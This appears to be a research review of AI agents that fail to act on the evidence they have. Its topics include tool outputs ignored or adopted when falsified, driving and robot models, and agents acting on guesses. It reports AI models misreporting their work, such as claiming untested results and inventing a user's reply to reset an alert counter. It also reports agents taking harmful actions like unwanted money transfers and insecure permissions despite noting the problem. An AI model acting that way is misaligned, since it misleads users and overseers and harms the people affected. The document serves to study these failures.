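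Mini-o3's average VEG was only slightly higher, at 0.063, but its crops had a noticeable effect much more often. Only 29% of them had a VEG within 0.01 of zero, compared with 81% of DeepEyes's crops. Another 34% of Mini-o3's crops had a VEG above 0.1 or below −0.1. Its helpful and harmful crops partly cancelled out in the average. The harmful share grew from 11% of first calls to 21% of fourth and later calls. Qwen3-VL-8B had the highest average of the three models measured, 0.198, and irrelevant crops barely changed its margin.

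### Calling without looking

The researchers then sorted every rollout (one complete attempt at a question) into four groups. A rollout counts as "calling without looking" if the margin already exceeded 0.95 before the first call, or if no crop had a VEG of at least 0.01. It counts as "looking without planning" if a crop helped but the model kept calling after the margin had passed 0.95, or reached the call limit. It counts as "calibrated" if a crop helped and the model stopped in time.

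| Model | No call | Calling without looking | Looking without planning | Calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 19.4% | 72.8% | 0.0% | 7.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 5.2% | 70.7% | 3.1% | 20.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 13.1% | 58.6% | 4.2% | 24.1% |
| Mini-o3 | 10.5% | 34.6% | 9.9% | 45.0% |

The similar figures for DeepEyes and Qwen3-VL-8B have different causes. Nearly all of Qwen3-VL-8B's rollouts in this group are there because the model already strongly favoured the correct answer before it called the tool. That was true of only about 40% of DeepEyes' rollouts. In the others, the model had room to improve, but the crop didn't help. A few of those crops made the answer clearly worse, which means the model did use them, so the label "without looking" doesn't fit those cases.

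Zooming in can be useful even when a model is already confident in its answer, provided a contrary result would change that answer. A random crop of the background gives the model no reason to drop a correct answer, so experiments that return one can't show whether the model would respond to contrary evidence. A better test would return a realistic close-up of a leather glove to a model that expects a rubber one.

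Other evidence does suggest that many of these calls play no part in choosing the answer. In about 58% of the rollouts classed as calling without looking, the model had already committed to its final answer in its reasoning before the call, compared with about 28% of the calibrated rollouts. Wang and colleagues suspect, but have not tested, that rewarding only final answers in training produces such calls. Methods such as CodeV (2025) are designed to train models to use tools more faithfully.

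On V\*, calibrated rollouts account for most of the accuracy the tool adds. For Qwen3-VL-8B, they added 7.6 points and the other groups lost a little, for a net gain of 6.9. This result is partly built into the method, because a rollout counts as calibrated only if its VEG is positive, and VEG measures movement towards the correct answer. The study also covers only small open models and one tool. Commercial models do not expose the probabilities needed to calculate VEG, but researchers could run the simpler tests on any model whose tool results they control.

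### Two copies of the same number

When an agent uses text or data tools, researchers can search everything it received for the correct value. *Same Simulation, Different Evidence* (Zhang, Chundur and colleagues, October 2026) gave agents 158 multiple-choice questions and PHREEQC, a program that simulates chemical reactions in water. PHREEQC writes a long report on each simulation. The agent can also have it write chosen values to a separate file, which shows more digits.

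The researchers compared two ways of delivering the report. In one, the tool's reply contained the full text, cut only if it was extremely long. In the other, the agent received a table of contents and had to open the parts it wanted. Developers often use the second method, saving long outputs to files so they don't fill the model's input.

One question asked for a pH, and the options included 2.750 and 2.751. The report contained the correct value, 2.751, but GPT-5.1 didn't open it. Instead, the model read its own file, which contained 2.75065, cut off the last two digits, and chose 2.750.

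PHREEQC always produces the same output from the same input, so the researchers could re-run all 11,007 simulations and see where each attempt went wrong. For GPT-5.2, the delivery format made little difference to how often the agent computed the right value. It made a large difference to how often the agent answered correctly after seeing that value:

| How GPT-5.2 received the report | Never saw any of the report | Computed the right value | Answered correctly after seeing it | Overall accuracy |
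|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full text | 0% | 65.0% | 95.3% | 67.7% |
| Table of contents | 60.3% | 62.5% | 82.4% | 58.0% |
| Table of contents, told to round correctly | 55.1% | 66.4% | 81.5% | 59.5% |
| Table of contents, told to answer from the report | 0% | 63.1% | 98.8% | 66.8% |

In a stricter comparison, the researchers froze GPT-5.2's work after its first successful simulation and continued from that point with each format. Over three repeats, accuracy was 71.2% with the full report and 61.8% with the table of contents. The simulation was the same in both cases, so the 9.4-point drop must come from how the agent received the output.

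Reminding GPT-5.2 to round correctly did not help. It still chose the truncated number in 17 of the 25 cases where truncating and rounding led to different options. Telling it that the report was the authoritative source eliminated those errors. The effect on overall accuracy is less certain, because another table-of-contents run, done alongside these tests without an added instruction, scored 63.3%.

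The agents here chose a less suitable copy of the evidence and transcribed it badly, rather than ignoring it in favour of a prior. That choice also lowers their test scores severely because the options often differ only in the last digit, although a chemist would seldom care whether a pH is 2.750 or 2.751. With the table of contents, GPT-5.4 left the report unopened in 42% of runs with no clear loss of accuracy, so final accuracy alone would not have revealed the behaviour. Claude Sonnet 4.6 left it unopened in about 10% of runs.

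Zhang and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Roh and Han in which agents that search documents often answered without reading the passages they had retrieved. A rule that rejected those answers raised accuracy.

### Misreported and invented results

A user who can't see a tool's output depends on the agent's account of it. Developers' system cards for new models now include some figures on how often that account is false. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards, describes a classifier that screened training episodes for final reports that contradict what the model did. In a set of tasks that all the compared models had trained on, it flagged 0.59% of episodes for Claude Opus 4.6, 0.46% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.18% for Mythos 5.1.

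The classifier flags only clear-cut cases, so the true rates are probably higher. It also covers any false claim about the work, not just claims about tool results. A separate audit placed each model in about 4,100 simulated sessions and scored "input hallucination", which means inventing or seriously misrepresenting files, tool outputs or earlier messages. Mythos 5.1 did this significantly less than earlier Claude models. The audit's scores help compare models but don't show how often users would encounter the problem.

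In one conversation, an early version of Mythos 5.1 rewrote the computer opponent in a browser game and offered two strategies. It then reported that the second "wins decisively" in its runs, although it had no tool for running code and had never tested either one. Anthropic used another system to translate the model's internal activity into words, and at that point in the reply the translations described an invented account of an experiment. This suggests the model had some internal record that the result was false, though such translations can be wrong. The case came from conversations that monitoring had already flagged, so it can't be used to estimate how often this happens.

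An agent can also act on an observation it invented. During internal use at Anthropic, Fable 5.1 was assigned to count consecutive alerts that had received no human response. It claimed that a user, whose name it made up, had replied "well done Claude!", and reset the counter. Anthropic lists this among erratic behaviours that appeared in fewer than 0.001% of monitored outputs.

### False results that replace correct answers

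Agents also accept false tool results when they could have answered correctly on their own, so training them to trust their tools more could make this error more common. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (September 2026), Yang, Song and colleagues tested 14 models with three kinds of tool and secretly altered the tools' results.

In web search results, the researchers replaced the right answer with a plausible wrong one, such as a former German chancellor instead of the current one. In document summaries written by a second AI model, they swapped a central claim for a false one. In the output of a code executor doing arithmetic, they scaled the printed numbers up or down by 1% to 100% and reversed the sign in half of the problems.

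The adoption rate is the share of these cases in which the false content reached the final answer. The override rate is the same share among only the questions the model usually got right without the tool.

| Tool | Accuracy without the tool | Adoption rate | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | 54.7% | 68.0% | 56.4% |
| Summaries by another model | 28.8% | 40.1% | 26.8% |
| Code executor | 85.3% | 35.5% | 33.5% |

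The high override rate for web search is partly reasonable. A model's knowledge goes out of date, and it should usually accept a search result that names a new chancellor. The researchers also fixed one false answer per question, so a repeat search could return the same claim. But the override rate stayed above one half for facts that never change. All 14 models could name Laika as the first animal to orbit the Earth, yet several switched to Albert II after reading altered search results. In about one in eight cases, the models accepted an answer that had nothing to do with the question, such as "11" for the name of the chancellor.

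The models differed most with the code executor. GPT-5.4-mini solved 93.1% of the problems unaided but gave the executor's false result on 49.1% of those it could normally solve. Muse Glimmer-30B did so on only 4.7%, although its override rate for web search was 59.1%. A model that rarely repeats one tool's false results may therefore still repeat another's.

Six models adopted false arithmetic results 40.2% of the time when the results came from a tool, but only 1.8% of the time when the same output was in the user's message. The models had no code executor in the second case, so they may have done more of the calculation themselves. Even so, a test that puts false information in the prompt could make an agent look far more sceptical than it is when using tools.

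Some models noticed the conflict and still reported the wrong answer. When two Qwen3 reasoning models adopted a false code result, their reasoning mentioned a conflict in 88% and 96% of runs and contained the correct value in 73% and 64%. Across all 14 models, only 4.2% of the final answers that adopted a false search or code result warned the user. Without Muse Glimmer-30B, the figure is 1.5%.

Instructions helped a little. Telling six models to check conflicting results with further tool calls cut adoption from 75.4% to 70.0% for web search and from 40.2% to 30.4% for code, with almost no effect on accuracy when the tool results were correct. Telling them to compare results with their own knowledge cut adoption further for search, to 67.6%, but lowered accuracy with correct search results from 94.2% to 90.9%. Labeling search results as low-reliability reduced adoption to 70.3%.

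Further training on search questions was no more effective. The best method trained models to prefer responses that resisted false results, and it reduced the adoption of those results by at most 4.7 points. Rewarding correct answers increased adoption in two of the three models tested.

The adoption results mostly come from small and medium-sized models. On a smaller set of search questions, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6 adopted about half of the plausible false answers, and their override rates were between 33% and 40%.

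Tools can also lower accuracy when nobody has tampered with them. *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (Żywot, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that direct access to tools cut Qwen3-8B's score on a set of expert science questions from 44.9% to 39.9%, while its scores rose on tasks that required looking things up. The paper attributes the loss to retrieved text overriding the model's correct knowledge. That would explain the scores, but so would the tools merely distracting the model.

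### Deference to a graph-prediction tool

Some tools make predictions that are often wrong, so an agent has to decide how much to rely on them. In *When the Tool Decides*, Wang and Vemuri (June 2026) asked agents to assign research papers to one of 40 subject areas. The agents saw each paper's title and part of its abstract, and could also consult a graph neural network, a model that predicts a paper's subject from its links to other papers.

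Qwen2.5-7B's final answers matched the tool's prediction 97.6% to 99.2% of the time, depending on how similar a paper's neighbours were to it. Agreement rose with model size, from 60% at 1.5 billion parameters to 97% at 3 billion and 98% at 7 billion. Wang and Vemuri call the agent a "parrot" and conclude that stronger models defer more to the tool.

The deference looks more sensible given their accuracy figures. Without any tool, Qwen2.5-7B classified 16% to 42% of papers correctly across the three groups, while the graph network got 30% to 71%, so the agent improved its results by copying the network. Mistral-7B and OLMo-2-7B followed the tool only 53% and 60% of the time and did worse as a result, scoring 32% and 36% on papers where the tool alone scored 49%.

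Wang and Vemuri also argue that the agent passed up better options. For papers whose neighbours mostly share their subject, an agent that could look up the neighbours' labels scored 81%, compared with 71% for the graph network. But these were separate agents, and the one with the graph network could not look up labels. Wang and Vemuri also calculated that always picking the best available answer would raise the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy by 12 to 22 points, though nobody could pick that well without knowing the right answers. A simple rule that chose between the tools based on the neighbours' labels slightly lowered overall accuracy.

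The calls themselves are better evidence of carelessness. The agent could ask for a score described as a warning that the prediction was likely to be wrong, and had enough calls to do so. In 83% of cases it made only one call, took the predicted subject and stopped. It is unknown whether the warning would have helped.

The trend with model size may not extend beyond this task. Most of the increase came between the two smallest models that could use the tool reliably, and the largest had only 7 billion parameters. In Yang and colleagues' tests, larger models generally adopted false results less often, though not with every tool.

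### When a result is surprising

How an agent should respond to a surprising result depends on how reliable the tool is and how reliable the agent is without it. Suppose an agent is right 90% of the time on some kind of question and a tool is right 99% of the time (these numbers are invented). They disagree, exactly one of them is right, and their errors are independent. The odds in favour of the tool are then

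$$\frac{0.10\times0.99}{0.90\times0.01}=11$$

so the agent should normally give up its own answer. If the tool is right only 70% of the time, the odds are about 4 to 1 in favour of the agent. A fixed rule, such as always trusting the tool or always trusting one's own knowledge, would be wrong in one of these cases.

Whether an agent should accept a tool's result also depends on what the result is. Code executors almost never make arithmetic errors, so an agent has good reason to accept a product that differs from its own estimate by 2%, but much less reason to accept a negative product of two positive numbers. Yang and colleagues' models adopted results with the wrong sign less often, which suggests some sensitivity to plausibility. But when the executor's output was wrong by a factor of 2 to 101, the models still adopted it about a quarter of the time.

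When the two sources are about equally likely to be right, or an error would have serious consequences, the agent should look for a check that doesn't share the tool's possible fault. Rerunning a calculation on a broken executor will produce another wrong number, while a rough estimate by hand could expose the error. If a crop misses the glove, it is better to go back to the original photograph than to request nine more crops. If the conflict remains, or the agent has no independent way to check, it should tell the user that the sources disagree and which one it followed.

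This also requires the agent to judge its own reliability well, which current models have trouble doing. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) reports a surprising number of cases in which the model stated an answer confidently when it was unsure. An agent that overrates its own answers will reject correct results from a good tool, and telling it to be more sceptical of its tools would make that worse.

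## Evidence recognised but not acted on in driving and interactive tasks

A driving model can recognise a stopped car ahead, write that it should stop, and still plan a path that hits the car. The evidence then has too little action authority, or influence over the action. Driving is a good setting for studying this because the action is a path, so researchers can measure the response in metres.

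In October 2026, Cercola and colleagues tested Alpamayo-1.5, a driving model from NVIDIA. It receives images from four cameras and a record of the car's recent motion, including its speed. It writes out some reasoning, then generates a path for the next 6.4 seconds.

### The same road with and without an obstacle

The researchers built pairs of scenes in CARLA, a driving simulator. The road, the rendering and the car's motion were the same in both, but one had a stationary obstacle in the lane, 8 to 30 metres ahead. They sampled six paths per scene and counted how many entered the obstacle's footprint. Across 144 obstacle scenes at six sites, 58.1% of the paths did, compared with 65.0% at six new sites.

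A linear decoder trained on the model's internal representation of the images separated obstacle scenes from empty ones with an AUC of 0.998. Yet the model drove into the obstacle's footprint in every scene where the obstacle was 8 to 12 metres away. On most of its paths at 8 metres, the model responded to the obstacle by braking almost to a stop, but it braked too late.

Some of these intrusions were unavoidable, because a car or truck 8 metres ahead leaves too little room to stop. The decoder's task was also easier than a driver's, because a driver must tell a stopped car from one that is moving away. When the researchers refitted their decoders on more realistic scenes, the decoders distinguished vehicles from empty road more readily than stopped vehicles from moving ones. The AUC of 0.998 therefore shows that the model had detected the obstacle, but not that it had determined that it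 needed to stop.

A bad plan might do no harm if the model corrects it while driving. The researchers tested this in a second simulator, built from recorded drives, where the model replanned continuously. They placed a stationary vehicle 40 metres ahead in 24 scenes. Front collisions rose from about one in four runs to about four in five. Gentle braking would still have been enough to avoid a collision when the vehicle was 8 to 24 metres away.

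An inserted vehicle might look unnatural, so a stricter test used a vehicle that was already in the recording, which either drove on or stopped. In 24 scenes, the model's car had to brake to avoid the stopped vehicle. The model slowed by about 2 metres per second compared with its run behind the moving vehicle, but still hit the stopped one in 13 of the 24 scenes.

### Speed history against the cameras

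Cercola and colleagues define the action authority of a hazard as

$$\Delta_h(e)=D\big(q(z(o_{h_1},e)),\;q(z(o_{h_0},e))\big)$$

Here $o_{h_1}$ and $o_{h_0}$ are the observations with and without the hazard, and $e$ is the car's recent motion, which is the same in both cases. The model combines each observation with $e$ into an internal representation $z$, from which it produces a distribution $q$ over paths. $D$ measures how far apart the two distributions are. If $D$ is near zero, the hazard makes almost no difference to the plan.

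In practice, the researchers used simpler measures, such as how far the average path moved. They took 120 recorded clips, ran the model with all its inputs, then removed or replaced one input at a time. Removing the motion history changed the distance travelled along the road roughly ten times as much as blanking the cameras did. The ratio was about 12 in another 120 clips that NVIDIA had flagged as unusual, such as those showing roadworks or dense pedestrian traffic. Swapping the model's written reasoning had the smallest effect. For sideways motion, the difference between the effects of removing the history and blanking the cameras mostly disappeared.

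The paired scenes are stronger evidence than the tenfold ratio that the model gives its cameras too little weight, because the right action in those scenes depended on what the cameras showed. The ratio doesn't show this by itself. A model that isn't given the vehicle's speed will mispredict how far the vehicle will travel, however well it processes the camera images, and an error of 1 metre per second adds up to 6.4 metres over the whole path. Blanking the cameras should change the predicted distance much less when nothing on the road requires braking.

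In another test, the researchers rotated a stopped vehicle 8 metres ahead so that it stood across the lane instead of facing along it. The share of reasoning texts that called for a stop rose from 10.4% to 99.0%, but the planned distance changed by only 0.41 metres. Most planned paths at this range already included hard braking, which left less room for a change.

### Adding a braking term while the path forms

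Alpamayo-1.5 generates a path by flow matching. It starts with random numbers and adjusts them in small steps until they form a path. Cercola and colleagues left the network's weights unchanged and added a correction to each step:

$$x_{k+1}=x_k+\underbrace{\Delta t\,v_k}_{\text{network}}-\underbrace{\eta_k\nabla E(x_k)}_{\text{braking correction}}$$

Here $x_k$ is the unfinished path, $v_k$ is the rate of change that the network outputs at step $k$, and $\Delta t$ is the step length. In the last term, which is the addition, $E$ is a penalty that grows when the path runs past a safe stopping point. Its gradient $\nabla E$ points in the direction in which the penalty rises fastest, so subtracting it pushes the path back towards a stop. The strength of the push, $\eta_k$, is low in the first and last steps and highest in the middle.

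The penalty depends on a switch that turns the guidance on, the distance to the obstacle's centre $\hat d$ and half the obstacle's length $\hat\ell$. The stopping point follows from these:

$$d_{\text{safe}}=\max(\hat d-\hat\ell-L_{\text{ego}}-b,\;1)$$

$L_{\text{ego}}$ allows for the part of the car in front of its rear axle, and $b$ is a safety buffer. In an invented example, the obstacle's centre is 20 metres away, its half-length is 2 metres, $L_{\text{ego}}$ is 4 metres and $b$ is 2 metres. The car should then travel no more than 12 metres.

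With exact geometry from the simulator, intrusion fell from 58.1% to 14.5% at the original sites, and all remaining intrusions were at 8 metres. In the 24 replanning scenes that required braking, collisions fell from 13 to none.

The simulator supplies the obstacle's exact position and length, and the researchers keep the guidance switched on, so the model doesn't have to decide whether or where to stop. It only has to form a path that ends in time. The result shows that the path generator can produce a safe stop, so an inability to generate one doesn't explain the collisions, but it doesn't show that the model can stop safely using only its own evidence.

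The researchers then replaced the exact geometry with estimates from small decoders that read the model's own image features. The table shows the share of paths that entered the obstacle's footprint.

| Source of the obstacle's position | Original sites | New sites |
|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 58.1% | 65.0% |
| Exact geometry | 14.5% | 6.0% |
| Decoder using summary statistics, one camera | 13.4% | 28.6% |
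| Decoder using summary statistics, two cameras | 16.1% | 18.5% |
| Decoder that keeps the image layout, one camera | 16.3% | 11.7% |

Much of the benefit remained without exact geometry, particularly when the decoder kept track of where things were in the image. But the decoders needed training on labelled scenes, and those trained in CARLA failed in the second simulator. Even after refitting, they could not reliably identify the stopped vehicles. Collisions therefore fell to zero only in runs with exact geometry.

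Guidance can also make a car too cautious. The researchers applied it to 273 recorded scenes in which most of the objects ahead were vehicles parked at the kerb and the car did not need to brake. Without guidance, the planned distance hardly correlated with the distance to the object (0.009), which is reasonable when the car can drive past it. Exact-geometry guidance raised the correlation to 0.678, so the car was adjusting its plans to vehicles it could have passed.

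Two other driving models also failed to respond properly to hazards. Senna, which outputs decisions in words, chose to slow down or stop 12% of the time whether or not there was a stopped vehicle, although it often described the vehicle. VaVAM receives no explicit speed input, but it collided in the same scenes as Alpamayo-1.5 and at the same rate, and it left the drivable surface in most runs. Removing the speed input alone is therefore unlikely to solve the problem.

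All of these hazards were simulated, so the collision rates are weak evidence of how often such a car would crash on a real road. Recordings of real driving provide few cases to check this against, because people rarely approach a stationary obstacle at speed. For the same reason, a model trained on such recordings may have seen too few examples to learn how to respond.

### Robot arms when objects move or cameras go dark

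*LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested robot-control models on altered versions of LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated tabletop tasks whose test scenes hardly differ from its training scenes. When the researchers moved, replaced or removed the target object, the robot arm followed nearly the same path as before. With a bottle of salad dressing gone, for example, it still reached for the place where the bottle usually stood. The researchers concluded that the models had memorised their movements instead of perceiving the scene.

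Later work supports only part of that conclusion. *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* (Chen, Hou and colleagues, 2026) examined 381 runs of π0.5, one of the same models, after changing the scene or the instruction. The arm carried out a familiar movement in 69% of them and at least roughly met the new requirement in 27%. But when the researchers moved the target by 10 centimetres, the arm followed it. When they swapped two objects and also shifted them, the arm used vision to guide its reach but not to choose its target. In all nine of these runs, it tracked the object in the familiar position instead of the one named in the instruction.

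Blanking the cameras also shows that these models need images. In *DeRail* (2026), replacing every image with a uniform average image cut success to near zero for the robot models tested, although the objects in LIBERO hardly move. The effect can be smaller for simple tasks. *Let It Be Simple* (2026) found that models could still do basic reaching without vision when layouts were fixed, but success on long tasks fell to 31.8% and 53.2%.

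Results also depend on which camera is blacked out. In *Blackout vs. Freeze*, Suh, Han and colleagues (2026) used the π0.5 model to control a real robot arm as it put a block in a bowl. The arm succeeded in all ten normal trials, in nine with the scene camera black, and in none with the wrist camera black. Testing only the scene camera would have made the arm look almost independent of vision. Proprioception, the arm's information about its own position, partly made up for the missing scene camera. A version of the model trained without proprioception failed all ten trials with the scene camera black.

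Falsifying an input can show that a model relies on it, even when removing the input does not. The robot model in *RageVLA* (2026) receives images and a list of detected objects with their positions. In the original layouts, removing the list left its success rate at 96.5%. Giving each object in the list another object's position cut the rate to 21.5%. The model could usually complete the tasks without the list, but it followed the list when the positions were wrong.

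### Correct counts and wrong clicks

The gap between evidence and action also appears in tasks without movement. In *ROSE*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) gave nine models grids of matching symbols with a few odd ones out. The models had to count the odd cells or give the coordinates of those in a particular region. Each question was a separate query, and reasoning was turned off where the model allowed it.

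Qwen3.6-Plus averaged 72.8% on the counting tasks and 35.3% on the clicking tasks. Gemini 3.1 Pro's average fell from 93.4% to 70.0%, while GPT-5.5's fell only from 95.4% to 90.1%. One trained person averaged 98.8% overall.

To make the comparison fairer, the researchers asked for a count and for clicks in the same region of the same picture. Among the regions it had counted correctly, Qwen3.6-Plus gave the wrong set of clicks 47.3% of the time, and GPT-5.5 did so 4.2% of the time. When Qwen3.6-Plus had correctly counted zero odd cells, it failed to give the required empty response in 81.7% of cases. The phone agents that clicked switches already in the right position made a similar mistake.

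A model can get the count right without finding the right cells, because missing one odd cell and counting an ordinary one as odd cancel out. Wang and colleagues therefore also used a click task, which asked for the coordinates of every odd cell in the grid. Qwen3.6-Plus got 80.3% of the full-grid counts and 67.1% of the full-grid clicks right, but only 37.7% of the clicks when a region marked in the picture limited which cells to include. Most of this drop came from applying the restriction. For the two Claude models, by contrast, more than half of the failed click responses broke the required format or were otherwise invalid.

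### One answer to an ambiguous question

*Seeing Is Not Enough* (Dai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on ambiguous questions, such as "What colour is the car?" about a photograph with several cars in different colours. A response counted as correct if it listed the possibilities or asked which one the user meant. On ambiguous photographs from COCO, a large image collection, the models committed to a single answer 95.8–100% of the time.

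The researchers then tried three changes:

- Asking the models to list the visible candidates first raised accuracy to between 15% and 89%. Many responses listed several cars and then answered about one of them.
- Marking the candidates in the picture left four of the five models at or below 10%.
- Adding instructions to inspect the marked candidates, judge whether only one fits, and then decide raised all five to between 87% and 91%. Almost all responses to unambiguous questions remained correct.

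Gemini 3.1 Pro was the exception. It reached 89% after listing the candidates and 76% with the marks alone.

Dai and colleagues attribute the errors to the models failing to use evidence they had already perceived. This is clearly right for the responses that list several cars and then choose one. But a single answer may also reflect a reasonable guess that the user means the most prominent car. The structured instructions changed both how the models examined the picture and what they treated as an acceptable response, so the experiment can't separate the effect of using evidence more carefully from the effect of being allowed to leave the question open.

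### Repeated moves in visual puzzles

In longer tasks, a model has to revise its plan as the picture changes. In *VisGym*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built 17 such tasks, including mazes, jigsaws and a simulated robot arm. The best of the 12 models they first tested, Gemini 3 Pro, succeeded in 46.6% of the easy versions and 26.0% of the hard ones.

GPT-4.1 reviewed the attempts for recurring errors. It found cases where models kept moving in one direction, repeatedly rotated an object by the same angle, or walked into a wall again after a message reported the collision. The models also did worse on average when the researchers removed these messages and left only the changing picture. They relied on the text to judge whether a move had worked, even though they sometimes ignored it.

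Some of this is a failure of perception. The researchers showed Gemini 2.5 Pro pairs of starting and finished pictures from two puzzles and asked whether they looked exactly the same. It wrongly answered yes for 80% of the pairs from one puzzle and 57% from the other. A model that does not detect the difference has no visual reason to change its move. GPT-5's success rate was often three to four times as high when the puzzle was drawn in text characters, which also suggests that vision is its main difficulty. These models date from 2025, and the results do not show how often their successors repeat moves.

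### One failure or several?

In all these cases, the agent's action doesn't fit the available evidence. But different changes correct the behaviour in different cases, which suggests that the causes differ too.

The most plausible explanation for the driving results is that the models learned to rely on a car's recent speed, which in ordinary traffic is a good guide to its next few seconds. In *When would Vision-Proprioception Policies Fail in Robotic Manipulation?*, Lu, Xia and colleagues (2026) found a similar shortcut in models that control robot arms. They let a vision-only model control an arm, then switched for ten time steps to a model that also received the arm's position. The switch did little harm in the middle of a movement but hurt performance when the arm had to locate its next target. The researchers argue that position signals are simpler than images and reduce the training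 error faster, so the model learns less from the images.

A robot arm can keep pursuing an old target even without a record of its past actions. *DeRail* changed an arm's instruction midway, for example from a red block to a blue one, discarded any queued actions and cleared the model's stored context. The arm often continued towards the old target because the current image showed the gripper close to it. When the change came 15 to 21 steps into one set of tasks, π0.5 completed the new task only 5.8% of the time. *DeRail* then compared the action the model proposed for the new instruction with those it proposed for competing instructions, and shifted the action further in the direction of the difference. This raised success to 54.6%. The model had been giving the image too much weight relative to the instruction.

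A wrong decision rule explains the errors on the ambiguous questions better than habit from earlier actions, since each question was a single query with no previous moves. Instructions about when to commit to an answer corrected most of the errors, while marking the objects did little for four of the five models. The clicks on empty regions in *ROSE* may have a similar cause, if the model treats every request to click as having a target.

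Weak planning is harder to isolate. *VisGym* gave models a picture of the finished puzzle at the start, so they didn't have to work out the goal. Success rose substantially on average, which shows that working out the goal had been part of the difficulty, but success remained far from perfect. Performance also improved as models kept more history, up to about four turns, then dropped when they kept the full record. Old moves and pictures can evidently interfere, but the models needed some of them to plan.

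An experimenter could separate these explanations directly by rerunning one failed action with a single change. The change could be to alter the history but keep the picture, state the decision rule explicitly, or supply the correct plan and see whether the agent carries it out. Cercola and colleagues came closest when they changed the speed history and, in a separate test, supplied the stopping point. They did not test whether an explicit rule, such as stopping for any stationary object in the lane, would have changed the path.

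## Unsafe actions on unverified assumptions, and checks before acting

A false belief does more damage when the model can act on it. If a model describes an X-ray it never received, a doctor may still catch the mistake. An agent that makes up a payment amount may send the money before anyone reads its reasoning.

Shayegani, Hines and colleagues (2025), in *Just Do It!?*, recorded such a payment in a simulated bank. GPT-4.1 got from a guess to a transfer in four steps:

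1. The instruction didn't make clear how much to send or from which account.
2. The model assumed that the user meant the whole balance of the checking account.
3. It entered those assumptions as the details of the transfer.
4. The simulated bank sent $2,350.

The model evidently read the balance correctly, but a balance isn't evidence that the user wants to send all of it. Nothing on the screen contradicted the guess, so this isn't prior override in the strict sense. *Hallucination as Exploit* (Zhang, Zheng and Yang, 2026) calls the general problem "hallucination-to-action conversion", in which an unsupported claim takes the place of a condition that the action requires and changes what the agent does.

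### Desktop tasks with a built-in trap

The transfer is one of 90 tasks in BLIND-ACT, which runs agents on full Ubuntu desktops in virtual machines. The tasks follow three patterns, with 30 tasks each:

- **Missing context.** The instruction looks harmless, but something the agent comes across makes it harmful. One task is to copy a text file into a comment on someone's post, and the file contains a death threat.
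- **Assumptions under ambiguity.** The instruction leaves out something important. One task is to run the script that tidies a folder. The folder holds two scripts, and agents often chose one by its name without reading it, which deleted all the files.
- **Contradictory or impossible goals.** One task is to protect confidential files by letting every user of the computer read and change them.

An AI judge, o4-mini, decided whether each agent set out to do the undesired thing and whether it succeeded. The researchers ran the tasks with the ordinary prompt and a "reflective" one, which told the agent to consider safety, feasibility and context, and to pause before each step to decide whether to continue.

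| Model | Set out to do it | Did it | Set out to do it, reflective prompt | Did it, reflective prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 95.5% | 57.7% | 82.1% | 50.7% |
| Llama-3.2-11B | 88.8% | 17.7% | 77.7% | 12.1% |
| o4-mini | 86.6% | 57.7% | 68.9% | 41.1% |
| GPT-5 | 85.5% | 45.5% | 61.1% | 29.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 84.4% | 54.1% | 44.4% | 31.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 84.4% | 21.1% | 88.8% | 16.7% |
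| Computer-Use-Preview | 73.3% | 43.3% | 63.3% | 30.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65.5% | 35.5% | 45.6% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 63.3% | 38.9% | 21.1% | 14.4% |
| Average | 80.8% | 41.3% | 61.4% | 27.3% |

Llama-3.2-11B and Qwen2.5-7B did less harm mainly because they were too weak to finish the tasks. Prompting helped Claude Opus 4 and GPT-4.1 a great deal and most other models less. Every task contains a trap, so the results can't show whether the reflective prompt also made agents refuse ordinary work.

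These percentages don't estimate how often agents behave this way in normal use, because the researchers first tried the tasks on several agents and kept only the tasks that reliably produced the behaviour. All nine models date from 2025 or earlier. The judge was too strict on the contradictory goals. In a hand check of 16 attempts at those tasks, it flagged ten, and people confirmed seven of them. The average of 87.4% for that pattern, the highest of the three, is therefore probably too high.

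In most of the cases, the agent put its goal ahead of the context, which is a different problem from putting its expectations ahead of what it perceived. In the death-threat task, GPT-4.1 quoted the threat and then worked out where to click to copy it. In the task about confidential files, o4-mini wrote that the requested permissions were insecure, recommended safer ones, and typed the insecure command anyway. Claude Sonnet 4 noted that a 20,000-gigabyte partition was unrealistic on a 54-gigabyte disk, then tried to create it because the user had asked for it.

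These models had the evidence, but it had too little influence on their actions, much as with the driving models that collided with obstacles they had detected. The behaviour doesn't depend on vision, since DeepSeek-R1 had the highest rate of all even though it can't take images and received only the accessibility tree.

Agents' behaviour in the ambiguous tasks is closer to acting on a prior. An agent that judges a script by its name relies on an expectation when it could easily have checked. In another of these tasks, the agent shared notes with the default setting, "Full Access", although the instruction suggested that the user barely knew the recipient. But an agent that was generally rushing to finish would behave the same way, and BLIND-ACT can't separate the two explanations.

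### Acting before the evidence is complete

*From Evidence to Action* (Lin, Cao and colleagues, 2026) measures how often agents act before establishing the facts that would justify the action. Its test, SafeActBench, has 656 cases in areas such as customer service, finance and healthcare. The agents work with tools and text records instead of screens.

For example, before an agent refunds a duplicate charge, it must confirm that the charge is a duplicate, that it still qualifies for a refund, and how much it was for. Reading the amount of a different charge doesn't count, even if the two amounts match. A program checks the record of tool calls to see whether the agent established every required fact before it acted. Reviewers examined 300 of the program's verdicts and disagreed with five.

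In 131 of the cases, the right outcome is a single action that the full records justify. The table shows each model's results in its associated agent software.

| Model | Acted too early (share of attempts) | Succeeded when it acted with all the evidence | Overall success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 38.8% | 100.0% | 60.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 45.8% | 97.2% | 52.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 38.9% | 100.0% | 61.1% |
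| Qwen3.8-Flash | 37.3% | 97.5% | 58.8% |
| GLM-5.2 | 66.9% | 97.7% | 32.1% |

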